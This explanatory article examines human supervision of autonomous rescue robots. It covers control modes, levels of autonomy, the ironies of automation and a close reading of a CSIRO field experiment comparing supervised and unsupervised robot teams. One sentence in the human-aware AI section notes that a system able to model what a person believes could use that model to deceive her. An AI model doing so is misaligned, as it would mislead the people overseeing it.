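# Human supervision of autonomous robots: when it is needed and how to support it

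## What supervising an autonomous robot involves

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person steering each movement. Robots that search disaster sites, inspect offshore platforms or explore other planets usually still have a human supervisor (or operator), who is responsible for the mission and can watch, direct or stop the robot, often from far away. The supervisor's work ranges from driving the robot by hand to leaving it alone for an hour and then reading what it sends back. Engineers developed much of the vocabulary for this work in the 1970s for vehicles on the seabed, when computers had just become small enough to take over part of the job.

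Most of the explanation uses one example, in which part of a road tunnel has collapsed with people inside. A supervisor at a base station outside the entrance sends in three ground robots. She sees a map, a list of messages and some camera pictures. These reach her over a radio link that rock and rubble keep interrupting, so at any moment at least one robot is probably out of contact.

No such accident happened, but robots much like these exist. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge by a team centred on CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In that competition, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams of robots searched underground courses for hidden objects, including mannequins that stood in for survivors. The final took place in September 2021,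 so the abilities described below are those of good robots at that time, and later robots may do more.

### What the robot does and what it leaves to the person

Each robot scans the tunnel with lidar, a laser rangefinder, and builds a map while working out its own position on it. It plans a route and steers around obstacles. A detector trained on example images searches the camera pictures for survivors and objects, and the robot records the map position of anything detected. The robots also share maps, so one can later explore a side passage that another passed without entering. In the CSIRO system, a robot would also drive back towards the base by itself to deliver data it had failed to send by radio, and would return when its battery ran low.

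That leaves the supervisor with less work than one might expect, but the remaining work is awkward, as reviewing detections shows. A detector makes mistakes in places unlike its training images, and it misses things if engineers set it to report only when nearly certain. Robinson and colleagues explain that the CSIRO team therefore accepted a high rate of false alarms and had a person check whether each picture matched its label and whether the position on the map made sense. To keep the number of reports manageable for that person, software on the robots tracked detections by location and sent fewer candidates to the base. A false report used up one of a limited number of submissions in the competition, and in the tunnel it could send a crew to dig in the wrong place.

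The supervisor also sets priorities. Software can compute which passage would add most to the map, but it has no access to information such as an escaped driver's report to the police that a minibus was in the eastern tube. When a robot falls over, gets stuck in a gap or loses track of its position, the supervisor has to notice and work out how to recover it. Someone also has to extend the radio link. The CSIRO robots could carry and drop small relay nodes, but choosing where to drop them involved so many considerations that the software never created the task itself, and the operator had to order it.

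The four levels of behaviour in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014), adapted from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, help explain why the division falls roughly there. The first is skills, such as holding a course, in which a controller keeps correcting the difference between where the machine is and where it should be. Next come rules, such as replanning if the path is blocked, and then knowledge, which means using an understanding of the situation to make a plan nobody wrote down beforehand. The last is expertise, which a person gains only by handling many different failures. Uncertainty increases with each level, which strengthens the case for involving a person. A route planner uses only the variables its designers included, so it can return the best path on the map even if that path runs through a section whose roof is about to collapse. Some of what Cummings wrote about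 the weakness of computer vision is now dated, but the point about missing variables is much less so, because designers are unlikely to have planned for the conditions in a collapsed tunnel.

### Supervisory control and its four modes

In supervisory control, a computer on the robot senses, decides and acts by itself for short periods and under limited conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally gives it new instructions or takes direct control. Unlike a remote driver, who steers the robot with a joystick, the supervisor usually lets the robot steer itself and corrects only its goal.

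In the tunnel, the supervisor's job begins before the robots move. She decides which tube comes first and how much battery to hold in reserve, then turns the plan into instructions that the software accepts. After launch, she monitors the robots. If one has not moved for two minutes, she has to diagnose why and perhaps intervene. An intervention is any action that changes what the robot would otherwise have done. *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams* (Hastie, Robb and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same job for robots on oil and gas platforms. The supervisor sets a goal, such as inspecting the north tower, and a planning program works out the steps. She may choose between alternative plans or approve only part of one, and she remains accountable for the result.

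The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combine "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The tunnel supervisor will have little to do for ten minutes at a time, while still being responsible for the robots, until two of them regain radio contact at once and send forty pictures and a fault message.

How much the supervisor does depends on the control mode. The CSIRO system offered four, which are easiest to tell apart at a fork in the tunnel. For example, the left branch might be wide and clear, while rubble half blocks the right one and the supervisor has reason to think there are people behind the rubble.

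In *teleoperation* she drives one robot over the rubble herself, watching its camera feed. Every movement depends on her link to the robot, and if the picture freezes while the robot is halfway up the heap, she has to wait. Meanwhile, she gives the other two robots almost no attention.

With *waypoint control*, the operator clicks on a point beyond the rubble, and the robot finds its own way there, avoiding obstacles where it can. She no longer steers, but she has to choose the next point each time the robot arrives.

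In *directed autonomy*, the robots explore by themselves and the supervisor adjusts their priorities. She can draw a shape on the map and give priority to everything inside it or to any path that crosses it. Robinson and colleagues found the second option particularly useful where nobody yet knows how far the space beyond extends. The robots then bid for the resulting tasks, and each task goes to the robot with the best position and equipment. The supervisor can therefore have the right-hand branch explored without choosing the robot or the route. Once the robots have received her instruction, they can keep following it even if they lose communication with her. The CSIRO team judged this its most effective mode in the competition.

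Under *full autonomy*, the supervisor launches the robots and gives no further direction. They may well take the clear left branch first, because their software doesn't assign a higher value to the blocked one. She finds out which branch they took when the map updates.

A robot can switch between these modes as it works. One robot can be under teleoperation while the other two explore, and a minute later all three may be exploring. Passing control between person and robot without an accident is a separate problem. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) likewise treats autonomy as a range from teleoperation to full autonomy, and argues that a robot's place on it influences how people and robots interact.

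### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A different set of terms describes whose permission an action needs. Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, calls a system human-in-the-loop if it works for a while, then stops and waits for a person's command before it goes on. A human-on-the-loop system can complete the task without waiting, but a person monitors it and can override it. His examples are weapons, and they make the contrast plain. The Patriot antimissile system can select a target but will not engage until an operator confirms. The Phalanx gun on a warship finds, tracks and engages threats by itself once someone has switched it on, and the supervisor has an abort button. Out of the loop, then, means that no person can affect the action at all. (People also use the phrase for a supervisor who has the button but has lost track of what is going on.)

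The tunnel robots mix these arrangements. Their supervisor is in the loop for survivor reports, since no report goes to the rescue crews until she confirms it. She is on the loop for the choice of route, since the robots move without waiting for her approval but she can redirect them. She remains on the loop even when the robots are fully autonomous, provided that she may still step in.

When an unreliable radio link fails, the effect depends on whether the robot needs approval to act. A robot that has to wait for approval stops, which delays the search, while one that needs no approval keeps going. Its supervisor is then out of the loop until the link returns, even if the design documents describe her role differently. If she presses the abort button, the signal may arrive too late to keep the robot from driving into a ditch.

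Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space engineering professionals for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. One described a mission with a delay of an hour or more and operations that last only a few minutes, so the spacecraft has to do everything itself. Another interviewee's company had let people abort an operation to increase their trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could put the whole mission at higher risk. Five interviews are too few to show how common such choices are, but they show that the power to intervene can be useless in one design and dangerous in another. The term "human on the loop" does not distinguish between these cases.

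### Levels of autonomy, and why one number misleads

The best-known attempt at a finer scale usually goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale has ten steps, here in a paraphrase of the version that Cummings reprints:

| Level | What the computer does |
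|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
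| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

At level 5 a human is in the loop, and at level 6 a human is on the loop with limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ in who is told what the robot does, and they don't specify whether anyone can still interrupt it. Level 6 is also less safe in a tunnel than its definition suggests, because if the link is down, the time for a veto runs out without anyone knowing it had started.

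No single level describes the tunnel robots well, because their level depends on the task, and an average would not describe anything they do. A robot steering round a fallen cable is at or near level 10. Choosing the next passage is at about level 7, and reporting a survivor is at level 5. When the robots place a radio relay, they are at level 1 for deciding where it should go and much higher for deciding which of them carries it there.

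Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. To report a survivor, the robot gathers data with its camera and lidar and makes a first analysis that there is a person at a particular spot. The supervisor then checks the analysis, decides what to do and sends the report on. For driving, the robot handles all four stages. They also argue that automation changes a person's work rather than merely replacing it, and the split makes it easier to see how. For example, a detector on the robot spares the supervisor hours of watching video but gives her a queue of ambiguous images to judge.

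A run labelled autonomous can still depend on people. Robinson and colleagues compared runs in which an operator could intervene with "Robot Autonomy" runs, in which the operator could not direct the robots after launch. In the "Robot Autonomy" runs, the operator still confirmed each detection, staff had placed the radio nodes beforehand, and a safety pilot followed each robot with an emergency stop. These measures were sensible, but they mean that "full autonomy" covered only movement and exploration, so the result does not show robots working without people.

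Researchers disagree about how useful even the better versions of these scales are. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, write that when their field has defined autonomy precisely at all, it has mostly treated it as a single scale of human involvement, a view they call narrow. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial systems, criticise the stages as well as the levels. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, they agree with him that models of types and levels may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real-life observations. Cummings offers the most modest defence, which is that the levels were never meant as rigid design criteria but gave engineers a language for arguing about designs. That seems about right, because a sentence like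 "The robot decides on the route and the person decides on the report" is a useful description of a design even though it does not predict how well the person will decide.

### The supervisor's state of mind

How well she decides depends partly on her *situation awareness*, which Smith and colleagues divide into observing what is there, understanding what it means for the task, and predicting what will happen next. The tunnel supervisor might see that a robot has stopped, realise that it has wedged itself under a beam, and predict that its battery will die before another robot can reach it. She can fail at any of these steps, and is more likely to when she is monitoring a machine that mostly works.

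*Workload* is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort.

Nahavandi uses *trust* to mean a person's willingness to rely on what an autonomous system does. Smith and colleagues note that both over-trust and under-trust make a human-robot team less effective. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the robot is in a given situation. A supervisor with calibrated trust would let the tunnel robots steer round rubble without watching them but would still open every survivor picture, because the same robot can be dependable at steering and poor at telling a person from a rolled-up tarpaulin.

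## The argument for building robots around human intelligence

Sooner or later, a robot in the collapsed tunnel will meet something its designers never planned for, and the supervisor at the entrance may know what to do about it. She might still fail to help, because she misreads what the robot is doing or because its software takes her instruction the wrong way. Many researchers therefore want engineers to design robots around their supervisors from the start. The case for this comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

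1. Robots in places like the tunnel meet situations that their designers did not foresee.
2. A person can often judge such a situation better than the robot's software can.
3. A person can help only if she understands the robot and its software interprets her correctly.
4. Her help can reach the robot in time, and it does more good than harm.

Conclusion: engineers should design the robot to understand, support and exploit human intelligence.

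The conclusion doesn't follow without premise 4, which is easy to leave out. A supervisor who knows exactly how to free a robot can't help if the radio is dead. Premise 3 matters for safety as well as speed. If a supervisor believes a stopped robot is waiting for her when its software is about to retry a slope, she may tell a rescue crew that they can walk below the robot.

### Understand, support, exploit

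In this argument, a robot *understands* human intelligence if its software has a model of what the supervisor knows, wants and expects, and uses it to interpret what she does. Suppose she tells a robot to go to the minibus. A program that took the command literally would send the robot towards the centre of the minibus. In *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues describe software they developed with fire services in Germany and Italy, using a mock tunnel accident. Their software instead combines general knowledge about cars with the robot's 3D map to find a spot from which the camera can look in through a window. Firefighters exploring an accident also move between such spots, so an operator can more easily understand what the robot is doing.

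A robot *supports* human intelligence by presenting information in a way that helps the supervisor judge well. For example, when a tunnel robot regains radio contact and has forty pictures to deliver, it can first send the one most likely to show a survivor, with a position on the map, and hold the rest until the supervisor has dealt with that one.

A robot *exploits* human intelligence when it acts on the supervisor's judgement where that is better than its own. If the planning software scores two passages about equally, it can prompt her to choose which to try first. She remembers the report of a minibus in the eastern tube, so she picks the passage that leads there. The planner then raises that area's priority for all three robots.

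A robot can do one of these things without the others. For example, a robot that sends its supervisor excellent pictures but cannot use her reply supports her judgement without exploiting it.

### Murphy's Law of robot autonomy

Premise 1, that robots meet unforeseen situations, is the least controversial. Doncieux, Chatila and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered AI and robotics*, write that current robots clearly have trouble reacting to situations their designers did not take into account. Engineers build robots to cope with some changes, but mostly ones they anticipated. Factories avoid the problem by simplifying the robot's surroundings and task, but nobody can simplify a collapsed tunnel in this way.

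Small mistakes can also grow. In the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for driverless cars, one vehicle did well enough to count as a success, but the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2011) records many close calls, several small collisions and a number of restarts with human help. Simple errors in perception cascaded into larger failures, partly because the sensing software produced probabilities while the planner had to commit to one definite plan. Driverless cars have improved a lot since then, so the case is better evidence of how failures spread than of how often they happen now.

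*Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* (Woods, Tittle and colleagues, 2004) argues that developers underestimate how much their robots will need to coordinate with people outside the laboratory. The paper also coined "(Robin) Murphy's Law", named after both the adage that whatever can go wrong will and Robin Murphy, a pioneer of rescue robotics. As Kruijff and colleagues quote it, the law is that "any deployment of robotic systems will fall short of the target level of autonomy", and that this shortfall creates or worsens a lack of ways to coordinate with the people responsible for handling the problem.

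The second part is more useful. A team might design its robots to search the whole tunnel unaided. The robots search most of it, and then one gets stuck. Because the designers didn't expect this, the supervisor has only a camera picture and a joystick, and no good way to find out what went wrong. The claim is only a rule of thumb, and a team that sets a low enough target will presumably meet it. But it is good advice for an ambitious team, because it is hard to design a way for robots to ask for help once one is already stuck.

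### Does a person really judge better?

Premise 2 needs more care. Cummings reports an experiment in which one operator supervised several robots in a search task. Results were up to 50% better when the operator could coach the highly automated system than when the automation worked alone. That is a best case from over a decade ago, but it shows that a person can improve the results of a system that already runs by itself.

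Cummings discusses two air accidents from 2009, one in which the pilot's judgment served well and one in which the pilots could not cope. After a US Airways jet lost engine power near New York, the captain decided to land in the Hudson River rather than try for an airport, while the flight computer held the right gliding speed, which is hard to do by hand. On Air France flight 447, ice caused the speed sensors to give false readings. The pilots lacked the knowledge or experience to handle the uncertainty, and the plane crashed. Whether a person judges better than a machine therefore depends a good deal on practice, and automation tends to give people less of it.

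### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. She was writing about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the easy parts of the job first. Operators can then be left with an arbitrary collection of hard tasks, and designers may have given little thought to helping them do those tasks.

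The operator then loses the skill to do these tasks well. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may perform like a beginner. He also cannot tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from his own clumsy control. The same thing happens in the tunnel to a supervisor who has hardly driven a robot since her training and now picks up the joystick for the one slope the software couldn't climb.

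An operator who has to take over from a failed computer also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants used to arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get that feel before they took over, but a computer failure allows no such time. Bainbridge concluded that the person taking over should be more skilled and have a lighter workload than average, but automation tends to produce the reverse.

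Studies of vigilance going back to 1950 suggest that the supervisor can't avoid this by watching the robots closely all the time. When very little happens, even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the robots instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the supervisor can't check each decision as the computer makes it.

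These problems can get worse as robots improve. Failures become rarer, so the supervisor gets less practice at handling them. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a tunnel robot with a slipping track may keep correcting its steering and appear normal on the map until it reaches a slope it cannot hold. This is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

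People also ask more of better machines. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) cites the "law of stretched systems", under which people use any improvement to work harder and faster until the system is again at its limit. A team whose robots become able to climb rubble will send them further in, where the remaining problems are more unusual. Greater complexity can therefore increase the need for good supervision even while the robot needs help less often. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

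However, Bainbridge herself said that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to do it automatically. A ground robot can often just stop, which an aircraft can't, so its supervisor has more time to think. The ironies are probably less serious for such a robot, although one that stops in a narrow passage may block other robots.

Attempts to help the operator can also fail. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea to the discipline that designs work around people. Its standard remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can worsen the problem they were meant to reduce. A robot built around human intelligence could fail in the same way,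 for instance by sending so many explanations that the supervisor stops reading them.

### Human-aware AI and human-centred robotics

Subbarao Kambhampati and his laboratory at Arizona State University have done much to develop a research programme called *human-aware AI*. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) observe that AI's most famous successes came either far away from people, as on Mars, or in contests against them, as in chess and Go. They suggest that early researchers were reluctant to work on cooperation partly because they worried it would be cheating, since people in the loop might end up doing most of the intelligent work. In many early systems people did fill in for the machine's limitations, so they had to be "AI-aware", whereas the programme aims to make the AI human-aware.

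For that, an AI system needs at least two models. One represents the person's tasks and goals, so that the system can anticipate what she will want. The other represents what she believes about the system's own tasks and goals. Suppose a tunnel robot turns round halfway down a promising passage because it has to carry data back into radio range. The supervisor thinks it is still exploring, so to her the turn looks like a fault. Software with the second model can predict this and either send her a short explanation or choose a route she would expect. (Computing which facts to explain is the problem of model reconciliation.)

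The programme contributes to the argument by turning the verb "understand" into something an engineer can represent and compute with. Sreedharan and colleagues insist that this takes more than adding a user interface at the end. They also acknowledge the risk that a machine able to predict what a person will believe can use the same model to deceive her.

Human-centred robotics starts from the robot's physical contact with a messy world. Doncieux and colleagues give the robot vacuum cleaner as an example of a robot that leaves too much of the adapting to its owner. When it gets into trouble, the owner has to find out why and change the home or how she uses the robot. They want robots to do more of the adapting, or at least to learn enough from a failure that they don't repeat it forever. A robot built around human intelligence must still be capable. Doncieux and colleagues say it should be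 highly autonomous, because otherwise it burdens the person it is supposed to help.

The Robotics and Semantic Systems group at Lund University adds in *Human Robot Interaction* that a robot should have some way to assess its own limits. The group wants to "make robots understand that they do not understand". Its studies also found that people's instructions can be incomplete or ambiguous, so a misunderstanding may well start with the supervisor.

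Coactive Design, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) introduced, changes the order in which engineers make decisions. Engineers first work out how the people and machines in a joint task depend on each other, and let that guide which autonomous abilities they build. Before writing the software that the tunnel robots use to place a radio relay, they would ask what the supervisor must be able to see and change about the placement. If they write the software first, they may find that it has no point where the supervisor can usefully step in.

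### The case for full autonomy

According to Cummings, the usual engineering view is to automate as much as possible, and many control engineers regard the human as a disturbance that they can and should design out. There is a good case for this view. A rescue robot is most valuable deep behind rock, where people cannot go and radio works worst, so a robot that depends on a supervisor will lack help where it is most useful. Even with a perfect radio link, people are slow, lose concentration, and sometimes break things when they take the controls.

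Bainbridge's ironies can also support full autonomy. If partial automation leaves a person with an impossible job, one answer is to automate that job too. Modelling the supervisor takes time that engineers could spend making the robot able to cope alone, and if autonomy keeps improving, much of the work on supervision will become obsolete.

The failing radio is an objection to premise 4, that help can arrive in time, and it is a serious one for teleoperation. In January 2011, Kruijff and colleagues had firefighters explore a mock tunnel accident with remotely driven robots. The runs suffered from signal loss, weak batteries and too little bandwidth for the video. Two of the three runs with one of the robots ended early. In directed autonomy, though, her help reaches the robots before the link fails, and after it fails, a robot with a good model of her goals is more likely to do what she would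 have wanted. The objection is therefore a reason to build more autonomy and more understanding into the same machine. For a mission with almost no usable contact, however, most of the case for supporting a person during the work no longer applies. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of NASA's Remote Agent, software for running distant spacecraft without a human in the loop.

Human slowness also counts against premise 4, and for fast events it is decisive. Bainbridge wrote that when a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant. A robot should therefore brake at the edge of a ditch on its own, while the choice of which tube to search next can usually wait a minute for a person. Supervision can still slow work down.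 A National Academies workshop report describes Cummings's finding that this could happen when uncertainty grew, as in a simulated accident, though supervisory control did no worse than manual control. Robinson and colleagues found that operators who were also supervising robots took longer on average to review what the robots sent. They suggest giving such operators fewer robots or fewer other duties.

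Failures that operators cause bear on premise 2, that a person often judges better, but they are hard to count fairly. If a supervisor drives a robot off a ledge because the video froze, an investigator could blame her or the video link's designer. Bainbridge noted that people who had collected figures on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, partly because some kinds of error are easier to discover than others. *Supporting Complex Robot Behaviors with Simple Interaction Tools* describes experiments at the Idaho National Laboratory on whether autonomous behaviours could reduce human error. The laboratory's robots could plan paths and avoid obstacles by themselves, and they requested help after repeated collisions or when they made no progress.

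That response seems reasonable, because bad steering is weak evidence of how well someone can judge where survivors might be. Kruijff and colleagues also warn that operators who do not know what to expect from a robot go back to driving it by hand, however capable it is, so some operator errors may result from the misunderstanding that premise 3 describes. But if supporters of supervision blame every human mistake on bad design, nothing could count against premise 2. Whether supervisors help has to be measured, and Robinson and colleagues did find a benefit in their field missions.

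### Needed now, or always?

Better autonomy may remove the need for supervision by making unforeseen situations rarer or by enabling robots to judge them as well as people do. The answer to this objection depends on whether one claims that robots need people now or that they always will.

The evidence supports the first claim for robots like those in the tunnel. Robinson and colleagues limit their conclusion in a similar way, recommending human-robot teams "for now". A rescue service choosing equipment this year doesn't need a stronger claim, because it can only use the robots it can buy.

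The second claim needs a different argument, one that doesn't rest on what robots currently do badly. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that no machine or person is competent in every situation, and that full autonomy is therefore barely possible. That may be true, but to work unsupervised, a robot only has to do at least as well alone as it would with a supervisor, who isn't competent in every situation either. In 2013, they expected the differences between human and machine abilities to last for "the foreseeable future", and they accepted that minimising human involvement could make sense in some manufacturing jobs.

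Other reasons for keeping people involved are more durable. Someone has to choose the robots' goals, such as whether to search the tube with more vehicles or the one where survivors have less air. The historian of technology David Mindell, interviewed in Robohub's *On the future of human centered robotics*, says that researchers who aim for full autonomy often overlook how many human intentions are built into even the most autonomous systems. He prefers "situated autonomy", meaning machines that can do a lot by themselves within human settings. Bainbridge expected substantial human involvement to continue because automating some tasks costs more than it saves and because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Responsibility, including legal responsibility, also stays with people.

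However, all these reasons could apply even in a tunnel where the robots never ask for help. They require a person to set the goals and take responsibility for the result, and she could do both without watching the robots work.

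## What supervisors added in field search missions

Whether a supervisor should also watch the robots and step in depends on how much worse they do without her. Measuring that requires sending the same robots over the same ground with and without a supervisor who may intervene. Robinson and colleagues did this with real robots in a study released as a preprint in 2022 and published in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2025. The study's title refers to 16 missions, but the comparison covers only 12, six with supervision and six without.

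### One supervisor for a whole team

The study took its robots, objects and scoring from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. In the final run, teams had 60 minutes to find 40 objects hidden in a cavern in Kentucky. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres, and it could submit at most 45 reports. CSIRO's team tied for the highest score and came second on the tie-break.

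DARPA allowed only one person per team to communicate with the robots once they had entered the course. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the rule was meant to limit human intervention and push teams towards more autonomy. The winning team's supervisor had used several computers at earlier events, but the team moved everything onto one before the final. Team CoSTAR gave its supervisor a software assistant called Copilot, which alerted the person when a robot needed help or had a critical problem, according to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025).

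A supervisor in the final could do well with very little driving. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) includes a timeline of team MARBLE's final run. The supervisor used teleoperation to launch four robots and for five interventions after that. The only other instructions were for one robot to drop two radio relays and for another to return home. The supervisor gave the return order three times while driving that robot through fog. The supervisor spent the rest of the hour watching video and checking reports, and part of the last five minutes searching stored pictures for objects the robots had missed. The team considered its few interventions crucial to the result, which may be right, but nobody repeated the run without them for comparison.

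### Four runs in caves

DARPA cancelled its cave event because of COVID-19, so the CSIRO team staged its own in natural caves at Chillagoe, Queensland. Robinson and colleagues later analyzed logs from four one-hour runs. The teams found 16 of 44 objects, four in each run. Ground robots detected 14, and the operator spotted the other two by inspecting the map. Operators teleoperated robots for a total of 8.65 minutes, or 3.6% of the time, to send them into new areas. The researchers credit this with two additional detections.

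Finding two of the 16 objects is a decent result for less than nine minutes of driving, but we can't tell from the logs what the robots would have found without intervention. The researchers took the small amount of intervention as a sign that full autonomy might be possible for this task, and designed a controlled experiment to test this.

### Twelve missions on three courses

The experiment took place over three days at a CSIRO test site in Brisbane, on ground that included a tunnel, ramps, stairs, loose rock and dead ends. The team rearranged the course each day and hid 16 objects in it. Two operators, who had each done about 100 earlier runs, did two 30-minute missions per course, the first supervised and the second unsupervised. Most missions used two tracked vehicles and one Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. One pair of missions also used a second Spot.

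In a supervised mission, the operator could drive a robot, set waypoints or change where the robots explored. In an unsupervised mission, he launched the robots and then only confirmed or rejected their detections. The totals for six missions of each kind were as follows.

| | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 as published, 79 by the mission tables |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
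| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Emergency stops and similar safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to first detection | 2:24 min | 3:02 min |
| Average time from detection to the operator's review | 1:43 min | 1:08 min |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1:41 min | 0:31 min |

The supervised teams covered about 11% more ground. (The published percentages are slightly lower, because they divide each difference by the average of the two conditions.)

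There were too few safety events to support any conclusion. In the supervised missions, a safety pilot stopped one robot before it could fall from a steep ramp, and another robot fell into a ditch. Without supervision, one robot got caught on equipment and another fell over in the same mission, and a third pulled on temporary fencing. Robinson and colleagues report one event per 563 minutes of robot time with supervision and one per 371 minutes without. But each condition had 19 robots running for half an hour, or 570 minutes in total, so the events must have been about twice as frequent as reported.

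### One mission supplies most of the gap

The difference in objects found looks less general once it is split by mission.

| Missions | Course | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

The unsupervised column adds up to 79, but the published total is 81. The two extra objects are probably a rope and a helmet from mission 8. A robot detected the rope 31 seconds before the end, but the operator reviewed the detection too late, and the helmet turned up only after time had run out. Robinson and colleagues write that neither object scored, yet their total seems to include both. By their own rule, the gap between supervised and unsupervised robots is eleven objects, not nine. If both objects counted, the unsupervised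 robots would have beaten the supervised ones by 16 to 14 in that pair of missions.

Seven of the eleven objects come from missions 5 and 6. That day's course had a new obstacle that left only a narrow gap, and much of the course lay beyond it. The team got through in mission 5, when intervention was allowed. In mission 6 the operator could only watch, and the robots failed to get any further. One robot did squeeze through a gap, but its software then generated no task for it to continue. The operator thought that driving the robot a short way past a chair, or setting a couple of waypoints, would probably have been enough.

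Without that pair, the score is 76 to 72. On the same course in mission 8, unsupervised robots found as many objects as the supervised team. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from one mission that went badly with no supervisor to intervene. That benefit is real, since a rescue service can't choose which missions will go badly, but six pairs are far too few to tell how often it would occur.

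Each course also contained one survivor mannequin, the most important object to find in a rescue. The robots found it within six minutes in all twelve missions, so it was probably easy to find, and supervision made no difference to whether the team found it.

### How much of it was driving?

Robinson and colleagues report that operators in the supervised missions spent an average of 2 minutes and 3 seconds on teleoperation, which they give as 7.6% of mission time, although it is 6.8% of 30 minutes. Elsewhere they put teleoperation at 1.25%, compared with 70% for directed autonomy and 12% for full autonomy. The lower figure may be a share of the robots' combined time, because two or three other robots keep running while an operator drives one. But two minutes would still be about 2% of that combined time, so the two figures are not quite consistent.

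By either figure, the operators drove the robots for only a small part of the mission. Most of their influence came from telling them where to look.

### Slower checking and a higher workload

Pictures go unreviewed while the operator is directing robots. In mission 1, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't open the picture until almost 11 minutes into the mission, and he scored it at 13:50. In mission 2, the robots took more than four minutes to find the same mannequin, but he scored it earlier, at 7:44.

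That is the most extreme case, but the averages also show the effect. Across the six pairs in the mission tables, the robots detected the mannequin an average of 54 seconds earlier with supervision than without it, but the operators opened its picture 17 seconds later. A rescue crew waiting for a confirmed report would not have benefited from the faster search.

The order of the missions weakens this comparison. The supervised run always came first, so by the second run the operator had already seen the same objects in the same places, which would make checking them quicker. The team also had not asked operators to optimise review time. On the NASA-TLX, operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when supervising. This is to be expected, but part of the difference may be because the course was still new to them in that run.

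The order is less likely to explain the number of objects found, since nobody directed the robots in the second run. However, the operator could correct a wrong label or position in supervised missions, while in unsupervised missions he could only accept or reject the robot's version. One operator said that in mission 1 he had worked out the location of at least one object himself, and that it would not have scored without an operator. Some of the gap may therefore exist because operators interpreted the pictures better, not because the robots moved better.

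A person also filtered out the false alarms in both conditions, so nobody knows what the robots would have scored if they had submitted their own reports. The experiment therefore measures what a supervisor adds by directing robots when a person is already doing the checking.

### Why operators stepped in

In the interviews, the most common reason operators gave for stepping in was to save time. One explained that a robot takes time to plan and that its top speed drops when it strays from its path, and he could avoid both delays by driving it himself. Operators also stepped in at narrow gaps and on rough ground. Others used knowledge that the robots' software lacked, such as that the Spot suited the branching tunnel better than the tracked vehicles did, or that a second robot should follow the first into the dark in case the first broke down.

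Operators also intervened for weaker reasons. One said that trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood than the day before, which made him feel more need to intervene. An operator gave "panic" as the reason for switching to teleoperation. One operator said the hints he had given in mission 1 probably weren't necessary.

Watching the unsupervised runs changed what the operators thought of the robots. One had expected the robots to run out of time because of the paths they took, and was surprised when they covered the ground anyway. He took this as a lesson to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to intervene. Operators also suggested showing such runs to new colleagues during training. These operators had still distrusted the robots after two years or more of practice supervising them, and seem to have needed to see them succeed without supervision.

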